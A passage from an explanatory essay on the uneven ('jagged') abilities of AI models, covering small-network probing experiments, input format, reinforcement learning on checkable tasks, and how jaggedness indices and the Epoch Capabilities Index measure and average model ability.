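Each board in the game has four records. Each record puts one of six weights into one of five slots, and a slot's sum is the total of its weights. The network has to predict whether the next board will be low, neutral or high, which depends only on the first slot's sum. In units of one twelfth, a board is low if that sum is 12 or less, high if it is 24 or more, and neutral if it is in between.

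The network also needs to keep track of a hidden switch, which starts off. A high board turns the switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it alone. The switch determines the odds for the next board:

| Switch | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Suppose the first slot contains weights of 2, 3, 4 and 4. They add up to 13, which makes the board neutral, so the network has to remember whether the last non-neutral board was high or low.

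Tsiokos trained the three networks only to predict the next board and never gave them the sums. To find out what the networks had learned, Tsiokos used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a quantity from a network's internal state. The probe read the first slot's sum correctly on 97–98% of new boards, up from 26–37% before the networks were trained. For the other four slots, its accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%.

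A person who can add up the first slot can also add up the second, and would consider these the same task. Training on a game that doesn't need all five sums does not require a network to treat them alike. The network may still have kept some information about the other sums, since a more flexible probe could recover them 38% of the time, compared with about 60% before training. When Tsiokos trained networks on a version of the game that needed all five sums, the simple probe recovered each of them 88–95% of the time.

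### Tiny average error, large failures

On average, the three networks' predictions were very close to the true odds. Tsiokos measured the gap at between 0.00007 and 0.0003 bits. A predictor that knew the current board perfectly but remembered nothing before it would have a gap of 0.0135 bits, at least 45 times larger.

Tsiokos then built 576 histories, each consisting of a low or high board followed by up to eight neutral ones. In the worst cases, the networks misplaced about 0.25 of the probability. They would make this error if they had the switch in the wrong position, because they would give a low board a probability of one half when the true figure is a quarter, or the reverse. A predictor with no memory had a smaller worst error, 0.188.

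Both results are possible because some of these histories are very rare. The chance that the next eight boards are all neutral is

(1/4)⁸ = 1/65,536,

so a complete failure on such a history would hardly affect the average. Tsiokos later added histories of this kind to the training. The errors on long ones got smaller, though other parts of the training had changed too, and none of the nine new networks met the standard for reliable prediction.

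Three of these later networks also made mistakes when Tsiokos tested them on all 24,435 possible combinations of sums. They misclassified 58, 328 and 87 boards respectively, for example treating a neutral board as low. In 433 of these 473 mistakes, the first slot's sum was within one unit of a cutoff between categories, though only 4% of all boards are that close to one.

### Having a sum and using it

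In further experiments, Tsiokos kept the training boards the same and changed one other thing at a time. The table shows how many of the 24,435 boards each of three networks misread before and after each change.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feed the network's own calculation of the sums into its prediction | 331, 725, 637 | 117, 43, 39 |
| Supply the exact sums as categories instead of as numbers | 317, 121, 10 | 0, 0, 2 |
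| Train on the true odds instead of on what happened next | 58, 328, 87 | 2, 1, 149 |

Tsiokos had trained the networks to calculate all five sums and predict the next board, but nothing connected the sums to the prediction. The networks got every sum right on about 80% of boards. Even when they put a board in the right category while calculating the sums, they often predicted as if it were in another. The first change was to connect the two parts, which removed most of these mistakes.

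The third change was to train the networks on the true odds of each possible next board. Normally, a network is trained only on the board that came next, so an unlikely board can push its predictions in the wrong direction. Training on the true odds almost eliminated the mistakes in two networks but increased them in the other.

Further training can also damage an ability a network already has. Tsiokos took three networks that could correctly add up all 1,555 possible sequences of weights in a slot, and continued training them only to predict the next board. After one training step, they got 393, 5 and 518 of the sequences right. With training steps a tenth of the size, they still got 1,554, 1,468 and 1,553 right. All 1,555 stayed correct when Tsiokos prevented the prediction task from changing the part of the network that did the adding.

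Gaps in the training data can't fully explain uneven ability, at least in this game. The networks in each comparison had trained on the same boards, but their ability still differed greatly depending on how they received a sum or whether they used it. Some mistakes remained even when Tsiokos supplied every sum exactly.

It is much less clear how far this applies to large language models. The networks had about 40,000 parameters and were not transformers. Each condition had only three networks, which often gave quite different results. The histories were also built to expose failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Pretraining may prevent the narrowest kind of learning in a language model, because text from the whole web requires a far wider range of intermediate results than one game does. The results from the networks that needed all five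 sums also suggest this.

A network of any size may have a low average error, and a probe may be able to read the right quantity inside it, but the network may still use that quantity incorrectly on some inputs. Larger models showed a similar pattern. They could recall a fact on its own but could not use it as the second step of a chain.

### The form of the input

Comparing numbers with categories is a controlled test of how much the form of the input matters, because both contain the same information. In one version, a network received a sum as a number between 0 and 1, and in the other it had a separate input for each possible sum, with a 1 for the correct sum and a 0 for all the others. Tsiokos suggests that numbers are harder to use because the network has to separate nearly equal values, such as 12/36 and 13/36, but has not tested this.

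Language models also receive information in a different form from people. A model gets the number 9.11 as a few tokens, not as a position on a scale. To handle a photograph, it typically converts small patches of the image into lists of numbers. A person would struggle to recognise anything from those lists. The format of the ARC-AGI puzzles instead favours people, who can take in a grid of colours at a glance, while Gemini 3 received rows of numbers.

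It can be difficult to tell whether a model failed because of its input. The screenwriter John August asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to solve a jigsaw puzzle from a photograph of the loose pieces. Codex matched the pieces badly and reported that it couldn't clearly separate them from the background and shadows. August photographed them again on a clean background, with a labelled grid. Codex then traced much better outlines but still failed to fit the pieces together.

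The poor photograph therefore explained one problem and hid another. This is a single anecdote, and Codex's explanation of its own difficulty may not have been accurate. But vision seems to be a common weakness, since Google researchers found that it accounted for 73% of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, a test of questions that people find easy. To measure the effect of the input, researchers would have to give a model the same problem as an image and as text, and check that both versions contained all the information required to solve it.

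### Tasks that a model can practise

In the game, training rewarded the networks for using one sum but not the others. Karpathy thinks something similar happens on a much larger scale, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy says an AI can practise a task only if it can start again, make many attempts, and have each attempt rewarded automatically.

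A model can write a thousand versions of a program that sorts invoices and run each one on test invoices in seconds. It can't restart a real contract negotiation with a supplier, each attempt may take weeks, and no program can determine for certain whether someone else would have got a better deal. The model may therefore become excellent at writing the program and remain mediocre at negotiating, even if a person would find the two jobs about equally hard.

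Karpathy considers practice on checkable tasks the main cause of the jagged frontier. Models improve quickly at mathematics and programming, and more slowly at tasks that call for creativity, strategy or common sense. The discoveries of 2026 fit this account well. But mathematics and programming also have precise definitions and a large written record, and AI companies have invested heavily in them. We can't separate the effects of these advantages just by looking at where models succeed. A better test would be to train copies of the same model with and without practice on checkable tasks, then compare how uneven their abilities are.

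Training with checkable rewards also can't be the only cause, because GPT-4 was already good at inventing shoes and bad at the brand case in 2023, two years before such training became standard.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by practice, is inefficient, and this may make its effects more uneven. A model gets something to learn from at every token during pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may have to write thousands or even millions of tokens to get a single bit of information about whether its answer was right, according to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

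For a rough comparison, suppose English text carries one bit per character and a token is about four characters long. Then 10,000 tokens of text contain about 40,000 bits. An attempt of the same length at a mathematical problem provides one bit at most. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the result is so predictable that it provides only 0.08 bits on average.

This doesn't make practice 40,000 times less useful, because most of the information in a text is about its particular wording, whereas the result of an attempt concerns exactly the skill the developer wants to improve. The progress in mathematics also suggests that models can learn a lot from such results. But if each skill needs so many attempts, developers have to choose which skills to pay to train, and a model's abilities will partly reflect those choices.

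### Which gaps does more training close?

If the main problem is a lack of coverage, more training data of the same kind should help. In Gans's model, doubling the number of known answers halves the average error. This would fit Mollick's impression that the newest models have largely stopped making simple errors. But the errors remain as uneven relative to one another as before. If the bridge's 1-metre and 4-metre spans were all halved, a person crossing it would still spend 80% of the walk on the longer ones.

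This result depends on Gans's assumption that new data lands at random, without favouring the longest gaps. If developers could find and fill those gaps, performance would become more even as well as better.

More data of the same kind is almost useless for very rare cases. Only about one in ten trillion random 15-puzzle boards is already solved, so Bhatia would need roughly ten million times as many random boards to expect even one solved board in the training set. Deliberately adding a few thousand nearly solved boards would take far less data and would probably work better. With a large model, it is hard to know which easy cases are missing, because nobody can list every kind of question people might ask.

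Extra training is even less likely to help with quantities that the task never needs. In the record-keeping game, normal training made the four unused sums harder to read. Changing the task so that it needed them seems to have solved this, but networks that also learned to calculate the sums as a separate exercise misread 473 to 815 boards, compared with 58 to 328 for those that only predicted.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, propose that abilities compete for a limited amount of adjustment during training. They predict that a larger model trained towards the same narrow goal will stay uneven, and that training a neglected ability can weaken the others. They give a worked example with two abilities but no experiments. Tsiokos's results are consistent with both predictions but hardly test them, because Tsiokos did not measure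 how training divided its adjustments between abilities.

A poor input format is a different kind of cause, because changing the input can remove the problem without further training of the skill. More training might also teach a network to handle numbers as well as it handles categories, but we don't know, because Tsiokos stopped every network in that comparison after 20,000 steps.

More training with checkable rewards could make a model more uneven. If practice in mathematics improves only mathematics, each new round widens the gap between the model's skill at mathematics and its skill at negotiation. The gap grows more slowly if some of what the model learns carries over to negotiation.

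The gap could also close less directly. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that progress in checkable fields has implications for AI research. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected models to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030. On this view, models don't need to practise negotiating contracts now, because they will first get good enough at AI research to find a better way of learning such things. This forecast depends on how much of AI research a program can check. Researchers can quickly measure whether a change to a model improves its score on a mathematics test, but it is much harder to measure whether the change makes the model a better negotiator.

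## How is unevenness measured against human ability?

To find out whether the gap between a model's skill at mathematics and its skill at negotiation is growing, we need to measure both on one scale. Raw test scores don't provide one, because tests differ in difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88% on a mathematics contest and 41% on a set of visual puzzles, but we can't tell from those scores alone whether the model was better at mathematics or the puzzles were harder. One solution is to compare each score with people's scores on the same test. The result then depends heavily on which people and tests researchers choose.

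### Counting in human standard deviations

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, set out a method in January 2026. They work at Google DeepMind, and their lead author is Meredith Ringel Morris, not the Morris who measured memorisation. In their method, a model and a group of people do the same task. If x is the model's score, μ is the people's average and σ is the standard deviation of the people's scores, which measures how widely they differ, then

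z = (x − μ) / σ

is the number of human standard deviations by which the model is above or below average. Suppose people average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10. A model with 75 points has a z of 1.5, which would put it ahead of about 93% of people if their scores follow a bell curve.

On some tasks a model is so far ahead of people that z would be enormous, and one such task could outweigh all the others. Morris and colleagues therefore replace any value beyond a limit C with the limit itself:

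z′ = max(−C, min(C, z)).

They use a limit of 3 as an example. They admit that any limit is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest choosing one that matches a percentile, such as 2.3 for the top 1% of people or 3.1 for the top 0.1%.

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's clipped values across all N tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ],

where z′ᵢ is the value for task i and z̄′ is the average over all tasks. A model has an index of 0 if it is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task. The highest possible value is C, for a model that is at the upper limit on half the tasks and at the lower limit on the other half.

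### Two Gemini models

The paper's worked example uses the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with 15 questions, and the first version of the ARC-AGI grid puzzles.

| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

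None of these values reaches the limit of 3. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between them:

Gemini 2.5 Pro: J = (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 = 1.50

Gemini 3 Pro: J = (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91.

The newer model was better on average (a mean z of 1.38, compared with 0.49) and more even. Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method and leave measuring real models to later work.

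Some of the drop from 1.50 to 0.91 was almost bound to happen, because Gemini 2.5 Pro already had most of the points in mathematics and most of its room for improvement was in the puzzles. A perfect score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the average in mathematics and 1.57 in the puzzles. A model that made no mistakes on either test would therefore have an index of 0.47, even though its answers would not be uneven.

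### Changing the choices

The table shows how the index changes under other choices. The first row comes from the paper, and the others are new calculations with the same formula.

| Choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Limit of 1 instead of 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary adults as the baseline in mathematics | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| People get two attempts at each puzzle instead of three | 1.41 | 0.83 |
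| People's puzzle scores have a standard deviation of 30 points | 1.38 | 0.96 |

Gemini 3 Pro scores as more even in every row, but the index varies widely. With a limit of 1, the model looks almost even, because the formula doesn't count how far it exceeds people in mathematics. With ordinary adults as the baseline, its index is more than a third higher than the published one.

### Which people?

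The third row matters most, because the published example mixes two very different groups. AIME takers are American school students who did well in an earlier round of the contest, while the people who did the puzzles were paid online workers. Most adults would probably solve very few AIME questions, so if we compared the models with ordinary adults, both would be at the limit of 3 in mathematics. The index would then rise, and the difference between the models in mathematics would disappear.

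The puzzle scores come from *H-ARC*, for which LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 946 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to try the harder of two sets of 400 puzzles. Each person got $10 to try five puzzles, with three attempts at each. People averaged 64.2% with three attempts and 60.2% with two, the number AI systems normally get. About a quarter of the participants dropped out early, and depending on how they would have done, the three-attempt average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%. LeGris and colleagues stress that the average reflects what a paid internet worker typically does at that rate of pay, not a fixed human ability.

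The standard deviation is a bigger problem. LeGris and colleagues calculated the share of people who solved each of 400 puzzles, and 22.8% is the standard deviation of those shares. It measures how much the puzzles vary in difficulty, but the index requires a measure of how much people vary in skill. A third of the participants solved every puzzle they tried and a sixth solved none, so the standard deviation across people may well be more than 22.8 points, although luck plays a large part when each person tries only five puzzles. If the true figure is 30 points, as in the last row of the table, the improvement between the two models shrinks from 0.60 to 0.42.

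Morris and colleagues consider both kinds of baseline useful. Scores for average adults are easier to get, but a comparison with experts is more useful for skills such as programming, where evaluators may want to know whether a model could help someone attack computer systems. An index that compares a model with experts on some tasks and average adults on others is hard to interpret, because the spread in its scores depends partly on which group was used for each task.

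*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, avoids this by proposing the same baseline for everything. A representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would do every task with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The tools must match because many AI systems can search the web. For those systems, a test of historical knowledge measures how well they search, so the comparison is unfair unless people can search too.

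Burnell and colleagues report the percentage of people that a system beats, rather than the number of standard deviations. This doesn't require scores to follow a bell curve, and no single task can produce an enormous value. But it hides all differences between scores higher than that of the best person in the sample. If ordinary adults took the AIME, both Gemini models would probably beat all or nearly all of them.

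One milestone in the framework is a system that beats at least half of people in every area, which means judging the system by its weakest ability. Coey (2026) argues in *On Jaggedness* that this standard is closer to incautious than cautious, because by the time a very uneven system's weakest ability reaches the human level, its other abilities will be far beyond that level, and anyone waiting for the milestone will be warned late.

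### Which tasks?

Morris and colleagues describe three ways to draw up a list of tasks. The first is to use the abilities that psychologists study, such as memory and reasoning. These fall into only about ten to twenty broad categories, so the results are easy to present. But a company may not be able to tell from a high reasoning score whether a model can do its accounts, and a list of human abilities leaves out anything that only machines can do. Burnell and colleagues also find large gaps in the tests available for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

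Another way is to list practical skills, such as writing or programming. Users can understand these more easily, and many tests for them already exist. But it is hard to decide how many to include. An American government database lists 232 work activities, and a European one lists about 14,000 skills. A shorter list is manageable, but someone has to decide what to leave out.

The third way is to look at what people use models for. Policymakers may care most about this, but patterns of use change quickly, and data on use can't include a task until people start giving it to models.

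How finely researchers divide the list also affects the index. Suppose we replaced the single mathematics test with nine, covering algebra, geometry and so on, and each Gemini model had the same z on all nine as it has now. When a share p of the tasks have one value and the rest have another,

J = (difference between the values) × √(p(1 − p)).

With nine mathematics tests and one set of puzzles, p is 0.9 and the square root is 0.3. The index falls from 1.50 to 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.91 to 0.54 for Gemini 3 Pro, although neither model has changed. Weighting tasks by use has the same effect if nine out of ten requests are mathematical. Grouping tasks too broadly can hide unevenness altogether. If we averaged mathematics and puzzles into one category called "reasoning", Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 0.49 and look like a person of slightly above-average ability.

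Adding a task can reverse the trend. Suppose we added one that nearly everyone can do and neither model can, so both models score the lower limit of −3. The index would be 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model would be more jagged because it had improved at the other two tasks but not at this one. Whether models are becoming more even by this measure therefore depends on whether the list includes tasks they still can't do.

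### People are uneven too

Nobody is equally good at everything, so Morris and colleagues call a model jagged only when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. People as a group find some tasks harder than others, and a model that does worse on the same tasks to the same degree has an index of 0.

This answers the objection for people as a group but not for individuals. If we gave one person the same tests and calculated an index, it would not be 0 either. Psychologists have long measured this unevenness, which they call dispersion. *Intraindividual Variability across Neuropsychological Tests* calculated the standard deviation of each person's standardised scores on 15 measures, which averaged about 0.87 human standard deviations in a sample of older adults.

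Buczylowska and Petermann (2018), in *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults*, gave 444 Germans aged 18 to 99 six tests, which included solving mazes, planning errands and listing words that begin with a certain letter. On average, a person's best and worst results were about two standard deviations apart. After adjustment for age, only 4% had a gap of one standard deviation or less.

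We can use these results to estimate a typical human index. If scores on N tests have an average correlation of r, the average of J² over many people is

(1 − r) × (N − 1) / N.

Buczylowska and Petermann found an average correlation of 0.25. With six tests, this gives 0.625, and taking the square root gives an index of about 0.79, close to the figure for older adults. With two tests, as in the Gemini example, the typical index would be 0.61. If scores also follow a bell curve, about one person in seven would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, and about one in 70 at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

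This comparison is rough because nobody has measured the correlation between AIME scores and puzzle scores in one group of people. If it is higher than 0.25, people this uneven are rarer than this comparison suggests. Still, an index of 0.91 on two tests is not evidence of an inhuman profile.

The index also ignores correlations between abilities, so it can give a model with a very strange profile the same value as a person with a common one. A person who scores one standard deviation above average on one test and one below on another has an index of 1.00. If the two abilities are unrelated, about one person in six has a gap at least that large. If they have a correlation of 0.8, as two vocabulary tests might, only about one in 640 does. To find out whether a model's profile is unlike any person's, researchers would have to compare it with the full set of scores from individual people, not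 just with the average and standard deviation for each task.

Strange combinations of abilities may matter more than the amount of unevenness. Coey points out that people are jagged relative to one another, and worries that AI is jagged in an "alien way" that our institutions aren't built for. For example, someone who knows enough to explain how biological weapons work can usually also judge whether the person asking means harm, but a model might be able to do only the first.

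Mitchell's warning about exams written for people also applies to psychological tests. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) explains that these tests are used to estimate a general ability from performance on a few tasks. A person who can repeat a long list of digits backwards probably has a good working memory. A model receives the whole list as part of its context, so the same result is much weaker evidence of good working memory.

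### Jumps between similar games

The jaggedness index counts every difference between tasks the same way. But a model that gets steadily worse as problems get more complex is easier to use than one that solves one problem and fails at a very similar one, because users can learn to expect the decline. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists both uneven results across tasks and collapses on complex problems as kinds of jaggedness that researchers have reported. Some of the differences between scores may also be due to chance.

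*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects with a program that invents two-player card games. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight and starts with ten chips. The players bet, can risk a chip to peek at one of the opponent's cards, and may have to choose secretly between "press", "hold" and "bluff". The highest total wins, with a bonus for a pair of jacks and a penalty for each king. Because the program invents the rules, a model is very unlikely to have seen the game before.

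Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches of 50 such games. No people took part, so a model's strength at a game is the number of chips it wins relative to the other models. The researchers described each game by five properties:

- how many different situations a player can face
- how much the best move depends on hidden cards and later play
- how much it depends on the opponent
- how useful a player's own hidden cards are for planning
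- how costly a slightly wrong move is

For each model, they predicted its strength at every game from its results at the other 49, using a smooth function of these properties. The function captures steady trends, such as a model's falling further behind as games get more complicated. The prediction errors that remain are a mixture of real jumps between similar games and the luck of the cards. The researchers estimated how much variance luck would produce and subtracted it:

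local unevenness = √(variance of the prediction errors − average variance from luck).

If luck accounts for all the variance, the result is 0. The unit is the standard deviation of a game's payoff when both players move at random.

Before correcting for luck, the variation in models' strengths from game to game was 62% as large as the variation between the models' overall strengths. After the correction, it was 34%.

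Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the highest local unevenness, at 0.35, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.17. The other ten models scored between 0 and 0.12. To interpret these values, Shadarevian and colleagues applied the method to simulated results with jumps of known size.

| Simulated results | True jumps | Measured local unevenness |
|---|---|---|
| The same strength at every game | 0 | 0.03 |
| A straight-line trend | 0 | 0.05 |
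| A curved trend | 0 | 0.11 |
| A trend with jumps | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Only jumps | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The method measures large jumps well, but a curved trend can show up as small jumps. A curved trend alone produces a value of 0.11, so most or all of the local unevenness in the ten lower-scoring models could come from trends that the smooth function did not fit.

A surprising loss doesn't always mean a model lacks a skill, either. GPT-6 Astra was the strongest player overall but did badly at one of the simpler games, played with only three cards. It had correctly worked out the ideal strategy, which includes frequent bluffs. Llama never folded the middle card, so each bluff against it lost Astra six chips. The result could have been due to chance, but it shows how a model's apparent weakness can depend on its opponents.

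The ranking of models by local unevenness was not very stable. Shadarevian and colleagues randomly split the deals in each game into two halves and ranked the nine models from the first round of the tournament separately on each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean an identical order. Llama ranked first and Qwen second in both, so the rankings differed only in the order of the other seven. The researchers conclude that they can't distinguish models whose local unevenness differs by less than about 0.1. The three models that joined later, including Astra, are even harder to rank because they met only one opponent in most games.

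The ranking by overall strength was much more stable. Strengths predicted from the 50 games had a correlation of 0.96 with results on ten new ones. Even with 40,000 matches, it is far easier to find out which model plays best than which one plays most unevenly. The published index for the Gemini models uses two tests and does not correct for luck. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes also checking whether a model's profile keeps its shape when the test conditions change.

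## How do scoring and averaging make ability look smooth or jagged?

Every measure of unevenness starts from test scores, and a score depends on how the tester marks the answers as well as on what the model can do. Suppose a task takes ten steps and earns a mark only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of attempts. A newer model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%. Anyone who marked the individual steps would see a gain of nine percentage points, but the final scores show a gain of 55.

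### All-or-nothing marking

The table extends the calculation to shorter and longer tasks. Like the earlier calculation for chains of facts, it assumes that errors are independent and the model never corrects them.

| Accuracy on each step | One step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
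| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

If a fifty-step task counts as passed only when every step is correct, a series of models that improved steadily would look useless for a long time and then suddenly competent. The same marking also makes a single model look jagged. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time usually passes one-step tasks and almost never passes fifty-step ones, although it is equally good at every step. If the tester gave a mark for each correct step, the model would average 90% on tasks of any length.

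Whether to give partial credit or score all-or-nothing depends on what the score is for. Someone who asks for ten shoe ideas can still use nine good ones, so partial credit makes sense there, but a program with one fatal error in fifty lines doesn't run. For forecasting how good the next model will be, scoring each step is more useful, because all-or-nothing scores give little warning of a jump.

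### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples. On arithmetic tests, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. These jumps worried AI safety researchers, because a dangerous ability might appear with as little warning.

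Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. More than 92% of the reported cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two strict measures, which gave credit only for exactly the right text or for picking the right option. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in GPT-3's answers to sums, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also tested the smaller models on many more sums and found that these models scored above zero even under strict scoring. By choosing a strict enough measure, they produced sharp jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any.

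Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation but thought it incomplete, because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long exact answer. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found some support for this view. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even when the measure gave partial credit. The sudden, late improvement of small networks in grokking also suggests that not every jump comes from strict marking.

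The two sides now hold similar views. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that a jump in an all-or-nothing score is poor evidence of a real jump in ability, not that real jumps are impossible. The jump in score matters to users either way, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. But if a model does well at short tasks and badly at long ones, we should check whether its accuracy per step differs between them before we look for a missing skill.

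### One number for many benchmarks

Strict marking can exaggerate differences in ability, and averaging can hide them. Few models are tested on all the same benchmarks, or standard tests, so their plain average scores are hard to compare. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

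Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. If C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. Two models can then get comparable numbers without having taken the same tests, as long as enough other models' scores link those tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

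Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks, ARC-AGI's grid puzzles and WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Expected result | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

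Suppose a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. The first score is typical of a model rated 150, and the second is typical of a model rated 140. A simple least-squares fit rates the model at about 148. This is nearer to 150 because ARC-AGI scores rise more steeply with the rating, so they locate a model more precisely. Someone who knew only the 148 rating would expect about 65% on ARC-AGI and 56% on WeirdML, overestimating the WeirdML score by 17 points. Epoch would not rate a model on two benchmarks alone, but a rating based on more benchmarks can still hide such gaps.

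Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show some of what the general index leaves out. In Epoch's example, a model with a general ECI of 155 has a mathematics ECI of 160. It does as well at mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160, so mathematics is a strength compared with other models. Because Epoch scales all these indices to the general one, they can't show whether models as a group are better at mathematics than at programming.

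### Why a single number fits, and what it leaves out

One number per model makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It also compared pairs of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, with pairs of different types. The median was 0.79 for one group and 0.68 for the other, though Epoch's page is inconsistent about which is which. The gap is small either way, so a model's rank in mathematics is a fair guide to its rank in programming.

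Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so any two benchmarks that cover both years will largely agree. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering only recent models might rank them differently. The single number is more reliable for comparing models released years apart than for choosing between two recent ones.

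Even a perfect correlation between tests wouldn't mean that models are equally good at different tasks. Suppose every model is better than most people at mathematics and worse than a child at reading clocks, and each new model improves a little at both. The two tests would rank the models identically, and the index would fit perfectly. But it would treat the clock test as very difficult, so the models' scores on the index wouldn't show the weakness they all share.

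*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) explains the jagged frontier in much the same way. People's scores on different mental tests correlate, and so do models' scores on benchmarks, but the abilities that correlate in people only loosely match those that correlate in models. Neither pattern is the natural one, and Lewis suggests that to a bat scientist, humans would have "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

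Missing tests can hide weaknesses too. As Lewis understands it, Epoch leaves out the vision benchmarks when it rates a model that can't process images. That seems fair, since a blind person's zero on a picture test wouldn't be a sign of low intelligence. But someone who needs a model to read photographs won't learn from its index score that it can't.

### Scales without a natural unit

According to Epoch, the ECI scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that nothing in the data can establish this. Each degree on a thermometer stands for the same increase in temperature, but points on a benchmark don't stand for equal increases in ability. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, we can say that the first is probably better at mathematics, but not that they are 50% better.

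The formula converts scores into capability, but the problem remains because the distances between capabilities depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Other curves would give other distances. Lewis points to a comparison in the paper behind the index, in which a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores practically as well as the S-shaped curve.

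Changes in the tests over time matter more. People design new benchmarks to separate the best models of the day. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Many of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models were good at. Both the ECI and a measure based on the length of tasks show faster progress from about 2024. Lewis suggests that the change in tests could explain both accelerations, though the evidence is "far from conclusive", since a real acceleration would look similar.

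The choice of scale can change how progress looks. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of software task a model could complete, so a gain of 15 points corresponded to tasks about eight times as long. Progress that forms a straight line on the ECI therefore forms an exponential curve when measured by task length. Lewis thinks neither scale measures capability itself.

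There is still a good case for using such scales. Epoch AI says most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years before the best models score near the maximum. Without a way to link old tests to new ones, we couldn't compare models over longer periods. Lewis accepts that a higher score is some evidence of a better model, and finds that replacing ECI values with simple ranks hardly changes the overall pattern. The formula also predicts how a model will do on a test it hasn't taken, and people can check those predictions whether or not the scale has a natural unit.

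Early thermometers had similar faults. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers made with them disagreed, and getting a proper temperature scale took a long exchange between theory and measurement. Lewis hopes for similar progress in measuring AI but doesn't expect it soon. Epoch AI calls the method behind the index "just an early attempt".

### An exam of easy questions

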